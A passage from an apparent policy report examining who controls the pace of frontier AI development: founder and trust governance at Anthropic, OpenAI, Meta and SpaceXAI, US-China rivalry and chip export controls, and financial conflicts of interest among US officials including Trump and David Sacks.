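Both analyses predate the 2026 share structure. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can now overrule the Trust if employees side with them. Employees hold special shares that let them vote on certain matters, roughly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive defeated its board with the backing of his staff. If Mowshowitz is right, a similar alliance at Anthropic has a formal way to win.

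The Trust has mostly appointed people who have run large businesses, and Mowshowitz regards the Trust as a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House. Executives from other industries may be good at questioning managers, but they depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to judge whether a model is dangerous.

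### Founders who control the votes

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's founders with Zuckerberg and Musk, who also kept control of their companies. Zuckerberg and Musk are less constrained because no trust chooses their directors.

In 2025, Zuckerberg held about 61 percent of the votes at Meta with about 13 percent of its shares, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. He can replace any director who opposes him, so he can order a delay, such as the delay of Meta's Muse model, without fear of being fired.

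Investors can still influence a founder they can't remove. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022, partly because of its spending on virtual reality. That October, the investment firm Altimeter publicly urged Zuckerberg to cut staff and spend less. Two weeks later Meta announced 11,000 job losses, though falling advertising income also gave it a reason to save. But Meta continued to lose more than $10 billion a year on virtual reality. Zuckerberg's control let him continue a project that investors disliked, and it could also let him delay AI development for safety or speed it up recklessly.

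Musk has similar freedom at SpaceXAI, which has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026, because he controls a majority of SpaceX's votes. SpaceX is a Texas company, so the Delaware duties do not apply to its directors. Texas also lets listed companies bar shareholders with less than 3 percent of the shares from suing on the company's behalf. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but he founded xAI the same month. He has not announced a slowdown at SpaceXAI.

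Control is also concentrated at Alphabet, Google's parent company, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes. Hassabis can recommend a pause at Google DeepMind, but he answers to Alphabet's management.

### What a slowdown would cost the people in charge

A delay that lowers the share price costs founders and staff money, and often directors too, since many companies pay directors in shares. At Anthropic, each founder held between 241 and 245 million shares at the end of September, including some options, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. A 10 percent fall from that price would cost each founder about $2 billion.

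The OpenAI Foundation also has a financial interest, because it owns about a quarter of a company that investors last valued at $1.25 trillion. A 10 percent fall in that valuation would reduce the foundation's wealth by roughly $31 billion. Its directors would then have less to spend on charity, though they would not lose the money personally.

| Company | Who could order a slowdown | Who could replace them | Money at stake | Publicly known cases |
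|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman or the company's board; the safety committee for releases | The company's board for Altman, the foundation for the board | $31 billion for the foundation if OpenAI's value falls 10% | Training pauses and a shelved model |
| Anthropic | Amodei or the board | The board for Amodei, the Trust for most directors | $2 billion for each founder if the shares fall 10% from the offer price | Training pauses and a postponed training run |
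| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody without his votes | About $13 billion for Zuckerberg for every $100 billion Meta loses | One delayed model |
| SpaceXAI | Musk | Nobody without his votes | A large loss for Musk, SpaceX's biggest shareholder | None |

Founders may feel less pressure than these sums suggest. Someone with $20 billion can lose $2 billion without living any differently, and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Founders may care more about their position in the industry, or about who would lead it in their place. Employees with smaller holdings have more to lose in practical terms, since a fall in the share price could keep them from buying a house or retiring early.

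Directors who own no shares can order a slowdown without losing money themselves. OpenAI's independent directors owned none in 2023. This left them free to fire Sam Altman but gave them no leverage over the employees and the supplier, Microsoft, whose support they needed afterwards.

### Do special structures restrain companies?

The events of 2023 at OpenAI are the best evidence that special legal structures do not make boards answer to a company's mission. OpenAI's directors had an unusually clear legal right to put the mission first, yet they gave way as soon as most of the staff could move to Microsoft. Companies can also drop these structures without opposition. xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped that status by May 2024, about a year after it was founded.

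Defenders argue that the newer designs correct particular weaknesses of the old one. OpenAI's safety committee can block a single release without dismissing anyone, which should provoke less resistance than removing a chief executive. The attorneys general can go to court to enforce written conditions. Anthropic's trustees can change the board gradually, and its founders' votes prevent outside investors from forcing directors out.

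These changes protect directors from investors better than from employees. If Anthropic's board ordered a long delay against the founders' wishes, many of the engineers it needed for safety work could still resign and join a competitor. They would have less reason to leave if every developer had to slow down, because no competitor could offer them faster work.

The pauses of 2026 do not show whether special governance structures make AI developers more cautious. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers with such structures, stopped more of their training than Meta or SpaceXAI are known to have done. But executives announced these pauses, mostly after accidents that also threatened their businesses, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's Trust forced them to act. The structures may have helped indirectly, by attracting cautious managers or making them expect questions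 from the board. It is equally possible that cautious founders chose the structures and would have paused without them. A much better test would be a case in which directors ordered a costly delay over the chief executive's opposition, but no such case has become public.

### What a public listing changes

Anthropic's listing in November made its public benefit duty easier to enforce. Previously, shareholders needed 2 percent of the company to sue over how the board balanced profit against the public interest. At the offer price, that stake would have been worth about $22 billion. They now need $2 million worth, or about 24,000 shares at that price. A charity or pension fund worried about safety could afford that, and so could an investor who thought the board was neglecting profits. In either case, a court would defer to any reasonable decision by the board.

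Anthropic's public shareholders have little power to replace its directors because they hold less than half of the votes. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic told them its structure could hinder an unwanted merger or an attempt to remove directors. Anthropic also warned them that it might delay or abandon opportunities for its mission. Investors who bought shares after that warning will find it harder to claim that Anthropic deceived them if it delays something for safety.

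Because the Trust elects most of the board, stock exchange rules also exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. Once most of the founders have left and their special share has gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to take over the board.

The share price still gives investors influence, as Zuckerberg found in 2022. Employees can see every day what their shares are worth, and a long fall could make it harder to recruit and keep staff. Listing may also make staff more independent. In 2023, OpenAI's employees could sell their shares only when the company arranged a sale. Employees of a listed company can sell on the open market once any initial restrictions end, so they have less to lose by supporting a board that dismisses a chief executive.

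OpenAI's planned listing need not weaken the foundation's control. Under the Californian memorandum, the company needs the foundation's written approval to issue shares that carry a vote on directors, except for some used in acquisitions. The foundation could let the public buy shares that carry no such vote. But the foundation's own stake would then have a market price, and its directors would see within minutes how much stopping a release had reduced the stake's value.

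## How far does rivalry between the United States and China set the pace?

An American law could slow every American AI developer but would not bind Chinese ones. In September 2026, President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails to AI because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). How much this rivalry speeds up AI depends on how close China is to the United States in AI, what its government and companies are trying to build, and how American restrictions have affected them.

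### The security dilemma

Two states that distrust each other can end up in an arms race that neither wanted. Each takes precautions because it can't be sure what the other intends. The other sees those precautions as a threat and responds with its own, which leaves both less safe. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950.

Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI fits the second condition well. The same data centre can be used to answer customers' questions, find flaws in a country's own software or plan attacks on another's. Governments also can't count AI capability as they count missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that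 two governments may therefore disagree about who is stronger, and might go to war because both expect to win.

American officials describe export controls on chips as a precaution against Chinese military use of AI. Chinese officials see the controls as an attempt to hold their country back, so they subsidise a domestic chip industry. Some Americans then cite those subsidies as a reason to hurry.

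### The case for speed

Advocates of faster AI development believe a Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of haste. Very capable AI might give the Chinese government military superiority, or help it suppress dissent permanently and extend its control abroad. AI is already useful in war. Späth (2026) reports in *The Great AI Game* that the Pentagon's Maven system, which used Anthropic's Claude, helped planners select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026.

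They also argue that a slowdown by American developers alone would achieve little, because Chinese developers could still cause a catastrophe and the United States would have less influence over safety standards and less to offer in negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

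Whether an American slowdown is worthwhile depends as much on the size of the American lead as on one's opinion of the Chinese government. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a slowdown would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 7 percent but raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 20 percentage points. It would then be worthwhile only if a Chinese lead were less than 15 percent (3 ÷ 20) as bad as a catastrophe. But if the United States were far enough ahead that the same slowdown raised the chance of a Chinese lead by only 2 points, it would be worthwhile even for someone who thought the two outcomes equally bad.

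### The case against speed

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race exposes the United States to three dangers. It might lose the race, it might end up in a war, or developers in either country might lose control of their AI. Loss of control would harm both countries, whoever built the system, so each has a reason to want the other's developers to be careful, but a race gives those developers less time for testing.

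The risk of war comes from the fear of falling permanently behind. States have sometimes attacked a rival before it became too strong, and a government might do the same if it believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. Rendall and colleagues doubt this would happen soon, because officials may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as science fiction and because both countries have nuclear weapons. But a government might take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. A race would also raise tensions over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips.

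If China is not yet trying to build superintelligence as fast as possible, an American sprint could also persuade it to start. Advocates of speed reply that China would see any American lead as a threat, whatever the United States said about its intentions.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that fear of sabotage could prevent a race for dominance even between states that don't trust each other. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

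They reason that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate all the others. Its rivals would see this as a threat to their survival and sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and bomb data centres if those failed. A state that expected this would not attempt to dominate.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection. They oppose a US government crash programme to build superintelligence because China would probably respond with sabotage.

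Critics doubt that the threat would work, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in their 2025 reply, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. An attack might destroy chips but leave the researchers, their methods and copies of their models. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Mutual assured destruction only requires a state to threaten retaliation, whereas sabotage would require it to strike first, in peacetime and perhaps on uncertain evidence.

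The threat of sabotage could also make AI development more secretive, because it would give governments reason to hide their best work and spread it over many protected sites. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such secrecy makes it harder for rivals to coordinate their pace. The threat might deter an open bid for dominance, but AI has so far advanced through a series of commercial releases, which offer no obvious moment to attack.

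### Is China in the same race?

Chinese policy documents stress using AI throughout the economy more than building one decisive system. In 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mostly concerns adoption in fields such as industry, science and public services. It calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

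Some American officials have been more explicit about a race. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues, who recount this recommendation, conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

Published plans can't rule out a secret programme, and the government could change its aims. Some Chinese companies are also more ambitious than the official plans. DeepSeek describes AGI as its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence.

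Private companies build China's leading models, as they do in the United States. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for its early work. Alibaba promised in 2025 to invest at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in AI and cloud computing over three years. Z.ai has taken money from local government funds, but it also sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026. It now faces some of the same investor pressure as Anthropic as a result.

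The Chinese state pays for a larger share of AI infrastructure than the American government does. In June 2025, Bank of America estimated that China would spend 600 to 700 billion yuan on AI infrastructure that year, including up to 400 billion from government. The higher total, about $98 billion, is only slightly more than Alphabet spent on all its capital projects in 2025. The Chinese state also invests heavily in semiconductors. A national chip fund set up in 2024 has 344 billion yuan, compared with 60 billion for a national AI fund set up a year later.

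Späth sees the contest between the United States and China as one in which the first to arrive wins. But he also finds that open models, which anyone can download, consistently catch up with the frontier within months. These claims are hard to reconcile unless a lead of a few months could become permanent, for example if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

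Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months.

The gap looks wide on the Artificial Analysis index, where Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 19 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Both comparisons leave out unreleased models, and American developers have held back several. The comparisons also measure model quality, not how many customers a company has enough chips to serve.

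Chinese developers can narrow the American lead through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Faster American progress gives them better answers to train on, so it may not extend the lead by much.

Anthropic postponed a six-week training run, and six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China. But Google and OpenAI kept working, so the United States lost much less time than Anthropic did. A company that pauses loses customers to its American competitors long before a Chinese model overtakes it. Competition among American companies therefore explains their day-to-day haste better than competition with China does. China matters more to government decisions, such as whether to impose a common rule. Companies also cite the Chinese threat in their lobbying, but that doesn't prove it determines how fast they work.

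### American chip controls, 2022–2026

Compute is easier to restrict than ideas or talent. According to earlier research cited by Akimitsu, this is because chips can be detected, counted and withheld, and very few companies can make them. The United States has used this advantage since October 2022, when it restricted sales to China of Nvidia's best AI chips and of the machines for making similar ones.

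| Date | US decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required for the A100 and H100 chips | Nvidia sold China modified versions, the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Controls extended to the modified chips | Nvidia designed the weaker H20 |
| April 2025 | Licences required for the H20 | Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed for 15% of the revenue | Chinese officials discouraged purchases |
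| December 2025 | H200 sales allowed for a 25% share | Few orders by November 2026 |
| November 2026 | New limits on remote access and on sales to five more countries | China threatened countermeasures |

The H200 decision was a large concession. By the measure that US export rules use, an H200 has more than six times the processing power of an H20. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits. Trump has suggested that China could buy them in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

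The government's share of the revenue raised legal objections, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. For the H200, the administration chose a 25 percent tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to China. Critics also argue that if China's having a chip endangers US national security, a payment to the US Treasury does not reduce the danger.

### Nvidia's argument and its sales

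Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that the United States gains when Chinese developers depend on American chips and software. In his view, banning chip sales to China frees Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, from its strongest competitor at home and gives it the money to catch up. In May 2025 he called the export controls a failure. Nvidia had a financial interest in this conclusion, since China brought in about $17 billion, or 13 percent of its revenue, in the year to January 2025.

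Supporters of the controls reply that China would build its own chips anyway, and that until it can make enough of them, every imported chip adds to what its developers can do.

Permission to sell chips to China has led to little business. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20 chips in the quarter to October 2025. A year later, its quarterly data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, and its forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Some H200s may still have reached China, since the forecast does not record actual shipments. But in November Bessent also described a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's efforts to develop its own chips. The government's 25 percent share has probably brought in very little.

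Chinese developers may still need more chips, even though they have placed few orders. Their government has discouraged them from buying American ones, and many rent computing capacity abroad instead. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

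### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often lawfully use chips in Malaysia or Singapore that it could not have imported. A rule issued on 16 November now requires sellers to have a licence to supply chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or about 20 other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance".

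That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The limit is therefore around 750 such chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which would be nearly three times the limit.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. It exempts American companies that meet reporting conditions. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence.

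The new rule followed a dispute about enforcement. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, of helping divert Nvidia chips to China. Bessent said four agencies wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but the Commerce Department had not done so. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with a businesswoman linked to Megaspeed. US security services reportedly suspected her of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe national security or company secrets had been compromised.

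The Commerce Department's export bureau issued the new rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never seen this happen before, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

If the rule ended all remote access, China would lose about a quarter of its AI compute. In Gan's model, the speed of research varies with the square root of compute, so research would slow to 87 percent of its previous speed (√0.75). The real effect could be smaller, because officials may grant licences and some companies will evade the rule. It could also be larger if Chinese developers rent their best chips abroad and use them mainly for training.

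### Did the controls slow China or redirect it?

They probably did both. Chinese developers themselves blame a shortage of compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, it said the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. Companies can have other reasons to blame a shortage, but DeepSeek's statement is more credible because the company was admitting a weakness in its own product.

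The shortage also encouraged efficiency. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for matching some of the best American models at a much lower reported training cost. Developers would have looked for such savings anyway, but Chinese companies had a stronger reason to.

Controls and Chinese subsidies have moved demand towards domestic chips, especially Huawei's. Developers have found the switch difficult. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but moved the training back to Nvidia's after persistent technical problems. Chinese chipmakers also cannot buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines and have trouble getting enough high-bandwidth memory. Bessent thinks they are "probably many years behind", though he has an interest in presenting the controls as a success.

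The average gap of seven months does not show how large the gap would have been without controls. Chinese developers had several ways around them, including stockpiles, smuggling and foreign data centres, so the controls could have had a real effect even if the gap stayed steady. They may have given the United States some time while making China more determined to do without American suppliers. If Chinese factories eventually produce enough good chips, the controls will lose much of their power to slow Chinese AI.

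### The dialogue since September 2026

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, their governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The two official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

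Such a channel could help after an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, if the victim were in the other country and mistook the agents' actions for a state attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require companies to report serious incidents at home, then agree on which ones to disclose to each other. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

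Bessent also said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing these methods could make both countries' models safer without either giving up its lead. But a good test for dangerous abilities can also help a developer strengthen those abilities.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a more general account, in which Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has announced a way to check the other's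 compliance, and none of these commitments limits how fast either country develops AI.

The agreements still do not cover chips. China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" with the rule on remote access and threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention AI chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's modest results may be close to the most that current relations allow. China is close enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits that would preserve the American lead. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

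## What do government officials gain from faster or slower AI?

President Trump has called appeals to slow AI down "a hoax", according to NDTV's *Trump's Family Invests Heavily In AI As He Resists Slowdown Calls*. He cites competition with China as his reason for opposing a slowdown, and he may be sincere. Officials can also gain from fast AI development through a rising stock market, a bigger agency, a well-paid job after they leave office, or shares they own, though some would gain more from slower development.

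### Six motives and how to detect them

| Motive | Why it might favour speed | Why it might favour restraint | Evidence that it is at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| National interest | A rival could get ahead | An accident could harm the country | The official held the same view before gaining from it, and keeps it when it becomes costly |
| Votes | Investment brings jobs | Voters fear AI or higher power bills | The official's position follows the polls, especially before an election |
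| Growth and share prices | AI spending raises both | A crash after reckless spending would hurt both | The official changes course when markets fall |
| Agency budgets | New programmes to build or buy AI | New powers to test or license it | The agency backs whatever enlarges it, whoever is in charge |
| Later employment | Developers may hire friendly officials | Cautious developers and safety groups hire too | The official treats a future employer better than its rivals |
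| Personal wealth | The official owns AI shares | The official owns a business that AI threatens | The official's decisions change after buying or selling |

Motives are easiest to tell apart when they conflict. An official who cared only about beating China would block sales of advanced chips to Chinese developers, while one who cared only about Nvidia's share price would allow them.

### The president and the voters

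In January 2025, Trump signed an order making it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (text reproduced by CustomsMobile). That July, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then Trump's AI adviser, called the consequences of losing the race "unthinkable" (Fortune, 2025). Trump had also signed an order on American leadership in AI in 2019, years before the current boom, which suggests that he holds the view for its own sake.

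Voters are much more worried. In NBC's November 2026 exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, according to NDTV Profit. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development.

If votes were Trump's main concern, he would probably support some limits. But the Constitution bars him from running again, and people who dislike AI may still choose candidates for other reasons. The House of Representatives, whose members face voters every two years, passed legislation on data centres' grid costs by 417 votes to 3. The vote shows how readily politicians act when AI might raise household bills, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would limit the training of new models.

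The economy gives Trump a stronger political reason to favour faster AI development. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. Trump has repeatedly tied his economic image to the stock market, according to Reporter.gr. Sacks warned in late 2025 that a reversal in AI investment "would risk recession". Shares in AI suppliers fell in September 2026 after Dario Amodei warned about continuing to build ever more powerful systems. A president who wants share prices to rise has reason to resist a slowdown even if he owns no shares.

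### What the president and his sons own

Trump owns a lot of shares. Adnkronos' *Trump e famiglia puntano sull'AI* describes a Washington Post analysis of the family's AI-related investments, published on 20 September 2026. Trump's accounts had made nearly 30,000 trades since he returned to office, including purchases of shares in the computer maker Dell, the memory maker Micron and GE Vernova, which makes equipment for power stations. In the first three months of 2026, the accounts traded securities worth between $212 million and $695 million, according to CBS News' *3,600 stock trades in 3 months* (2026).

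The totals are imprecise because officials report the value of each trade as a range. In a later review, the Post estimated that Trump held between $13 million and $62 million of Nvidia shares at the end of August, up from at most $1.3 million at the end of 2024. Reuters could not immediately verify the estimate, according to NDTV's *Trump's Stake In Nvidia Rose To $62 Million In August-End*.

The family also has interests in private companies and start-ups:

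| Family member | Investment vehicle | Links to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump Jr. | 1789 Capital, where he is a partner | The chip designer Cerebras, the search company Perplexity, and xAI, now part of SpaceX |
| Eric Trump | American Ventures, part of the investment firm Dominari | Defence and robotics companies, including one that uses AI to analyse satellite data |
| Both sons | American Data Centers, since merged into American Bitcoin | American Bitcoin's majority owner is developing a large data centre in Texas |
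| The president, through a trust | Trump Media, which owns Truth Social | An agreed merger with a nuclear fusion company that hopes to power data centres |

The White House denies any conflict of interest. Its spokesman, Davis Ingle, said independent managers make all the president's investments, using computerised portfolios that copy share indexes such as the Schwab 1000. He said neither Trump nor his family could influence what the managers bought or when. 1789 Capital said Donald Trump Jr. acts as a private citizen. Spokespeople for both sons told The Daily Beast that they are "passive" investors who do not deal with federal agencies on behalf of these companies.

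The number of trades fits Ingle's description fairly well. A manager who copies an index of 1,000 companies by buying each company's shares separately will make a huge number of small trades, and 30,000 trades is only 30 per company. But Trump's accounts also bought nearly 100 municipal bonds in September, so at least part of the portfolio doesn't copy a share index. Ingle's description would be easier to check if the filings gave exact amounts, because anyone could then see whether the accounts held a larger proportion of AI shares than the index.

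Even if Ingle is right, Trump still has a conflict of interest, because he can gain from a policy decision no matter who chose his shares. Richard Painter, the chief ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, made this point in *Trump Discloses Hundreds of Stock Trades, Including Nvidia, SpaceX* (Mollman, 2026). He said that outside managers ease the worry that an official trades on secret information, but do nothing about policies that raise the value of the official's investments.

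A blind trust would do more, because its trustee can sell the original assets and buy others without telling the owner, who eventually cannot know which companies a decision would enrich. A family statement in May claimed that the assets were in such a trust, according to Fortune (2026). *Trump’s AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Post's finding that they were not.

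### Do these holdings explain the policy?

Several trades came close to official announcements. In December 2025, Trump's accounts bought up to $1 million of bonds in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, in the week before the Energy Department announced that it had joined a research programme. The accounts sold between $1 million and $5 million of CoreWeave bonds the day after the announcement, then bought a similar amount again. The Daily Beast's *Trump Cashed In One Day After Handing Tech Firm Major Deal* concedes that Trump may have made millions or nothing. It seems more likely that he made little or nothing. CoreWeave's shares rose almost 20 percent on the news, but bond prices seldom jump that much because bonds repay a fixed sum.

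The accounts also bought up to $1 million of Nvidia shares in January 2026, days before the Commerce Department formally relaxed its chip export rules, according to Newsbomb's *Ο Τραμπ κατείχε μετοχές στη Nvidia αξίας έως και 62 εκατ. δολαρίων*. But Trump had announced the change in December, so investors could already have known about it.

With 30,000 trades in 20 months, or about 50 a day, some were bound to fall just before important news. A better test would compare all the purchases made before good news about a company with all those made before bad news. If the managers knew nothing in advance, the purchases should show no pattern.

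The Nvidia shares are also a small part of Trump's fortune, which Forbes put at $6.5 billion in January 2026. Even if the shares are worth $62 million, the highest estimate, a 10 percent fall in Nvidia's price would cost him $6.2 million, or about 0.1 percent of his wealth. The family's private companies could matter more, but outsiders cannot easily value them.

The Trump administration's decisions on chips do not consistently serve Nvidia's interests either. Letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China helped the company, but the November 2026 rule on remote access could hurt it. Trade diplomacy may explain some of this. Al Bayan's *التكنولوجيا الأمريكية في شباك المصالح* (2026) reports that Trump suggested on 16 November that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back from restricting Megaspeed, the company suspected of diverting chips, to avoid a crisis with China.

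Trump's holdings give him a conflict of interest, but the public evidence does not show that they changed his AI policy. In an August 2026 Reuters poll quoted by Senate Democrats, 69 percent of respondents, including half of Republicans, thought his business interests affect his decisions. Trump had told the New York Times in January that he "found out that nobody cared" about such conflicts, according to The Journal.

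### Why the law does not stop him

The main U.S. federal conflict-of-interest law, section 208 of the criminal code (*Acts affecting a personal financial interest*), forbids executive branch officials to participate personally and substantially in a government matter that affects their own finances. The ban also covers matters that affect the finances of a spouse, a child under 18, or a company with which the official is negotiating a job.

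Section 202 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code exempts the president, the vice president, members of Congress and federal judges from section 208. The Office of Government Ethics has long advised presidents to act as if section 208 applied to them, but this is only guidance. Even without the exemption, the investments of Trump's adult sons would not normally count as his.

The exemption does not cover the law against bribery, though a 2024 Supreme Court ruling made it much harder to prosecute a president for official acts. Trump must also disclose his trades. The Daily Beast reported that he had to pay a $200 fine for disclosing tens of millions of dollars' worth of them late.

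### How David Sacks kept his investments

Other officials can ask for a waiver. Under section 208, the person who appointed an official may allow them to work on a matter despite a financial interest, after deciding in writing that the interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. For members of some advisory committees, the government only has to decide that its need for their services outweighs the risk of a conflict of interest.

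Sacks joined the White House as a special government employee, a temporary official who may work up to 130 days in any 365 and keep a private job. He remained a partner at Craft Ventures, his investment firm. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* reported that a memo of 5 March 2025 waived any conflict over matters "of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", meaning rules for the whole cryptocurrency industry. In a memo on his AI investments posted that June, the White House said he was selling his stakes in leading AI developers and large data-centre companies, such as xAI and Meta, according to Axios (2025).

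Sacks and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with some link to AI. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers" that were "like a presidential pardon in advance". Sacks replied on his podcast that the job had cost him money because he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. The Public's Radio reports both Clark's criticism and Sacks's response.

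The 130-day limit, which averages two and a half days a week over a full year, caused another dispute. In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and seven other lawmakers wrote to Sacks that he would already have passed the limit if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. According to their letter, Craft said Sacks was dividing his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay within it (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). The lawmakers asked for a list of the days he had worked, because no public record of them existed.

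Sacks has since given up that role but co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and still seems to influence AI policy. Trump rejected an order on AI and cybersecurity hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May 2026, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The version Trump signed on 2 June cut a voluntary government review of new models from 90 days to 30. MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) reported that Sacks used the phrase because developers could take part without delaying their models.

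This is stronger evidence of an adviser affecting the speed of AI than anything in Trump's trading records, though the review was voluntary and the change saved developers at most 60 days per model. It does not show that Sacks acted for money. Craft's investments include Replit, an AI coding company that could profit from getting better models sooner, but many investors with no government post also oppose such reviews, and Sacks would probably have opposed them without the waiver. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist and now an opponent of Sacks's policies, told NPR that he was troubled more by Sacks's judgment than by his conflicts of interest.

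### Agencies and later careers

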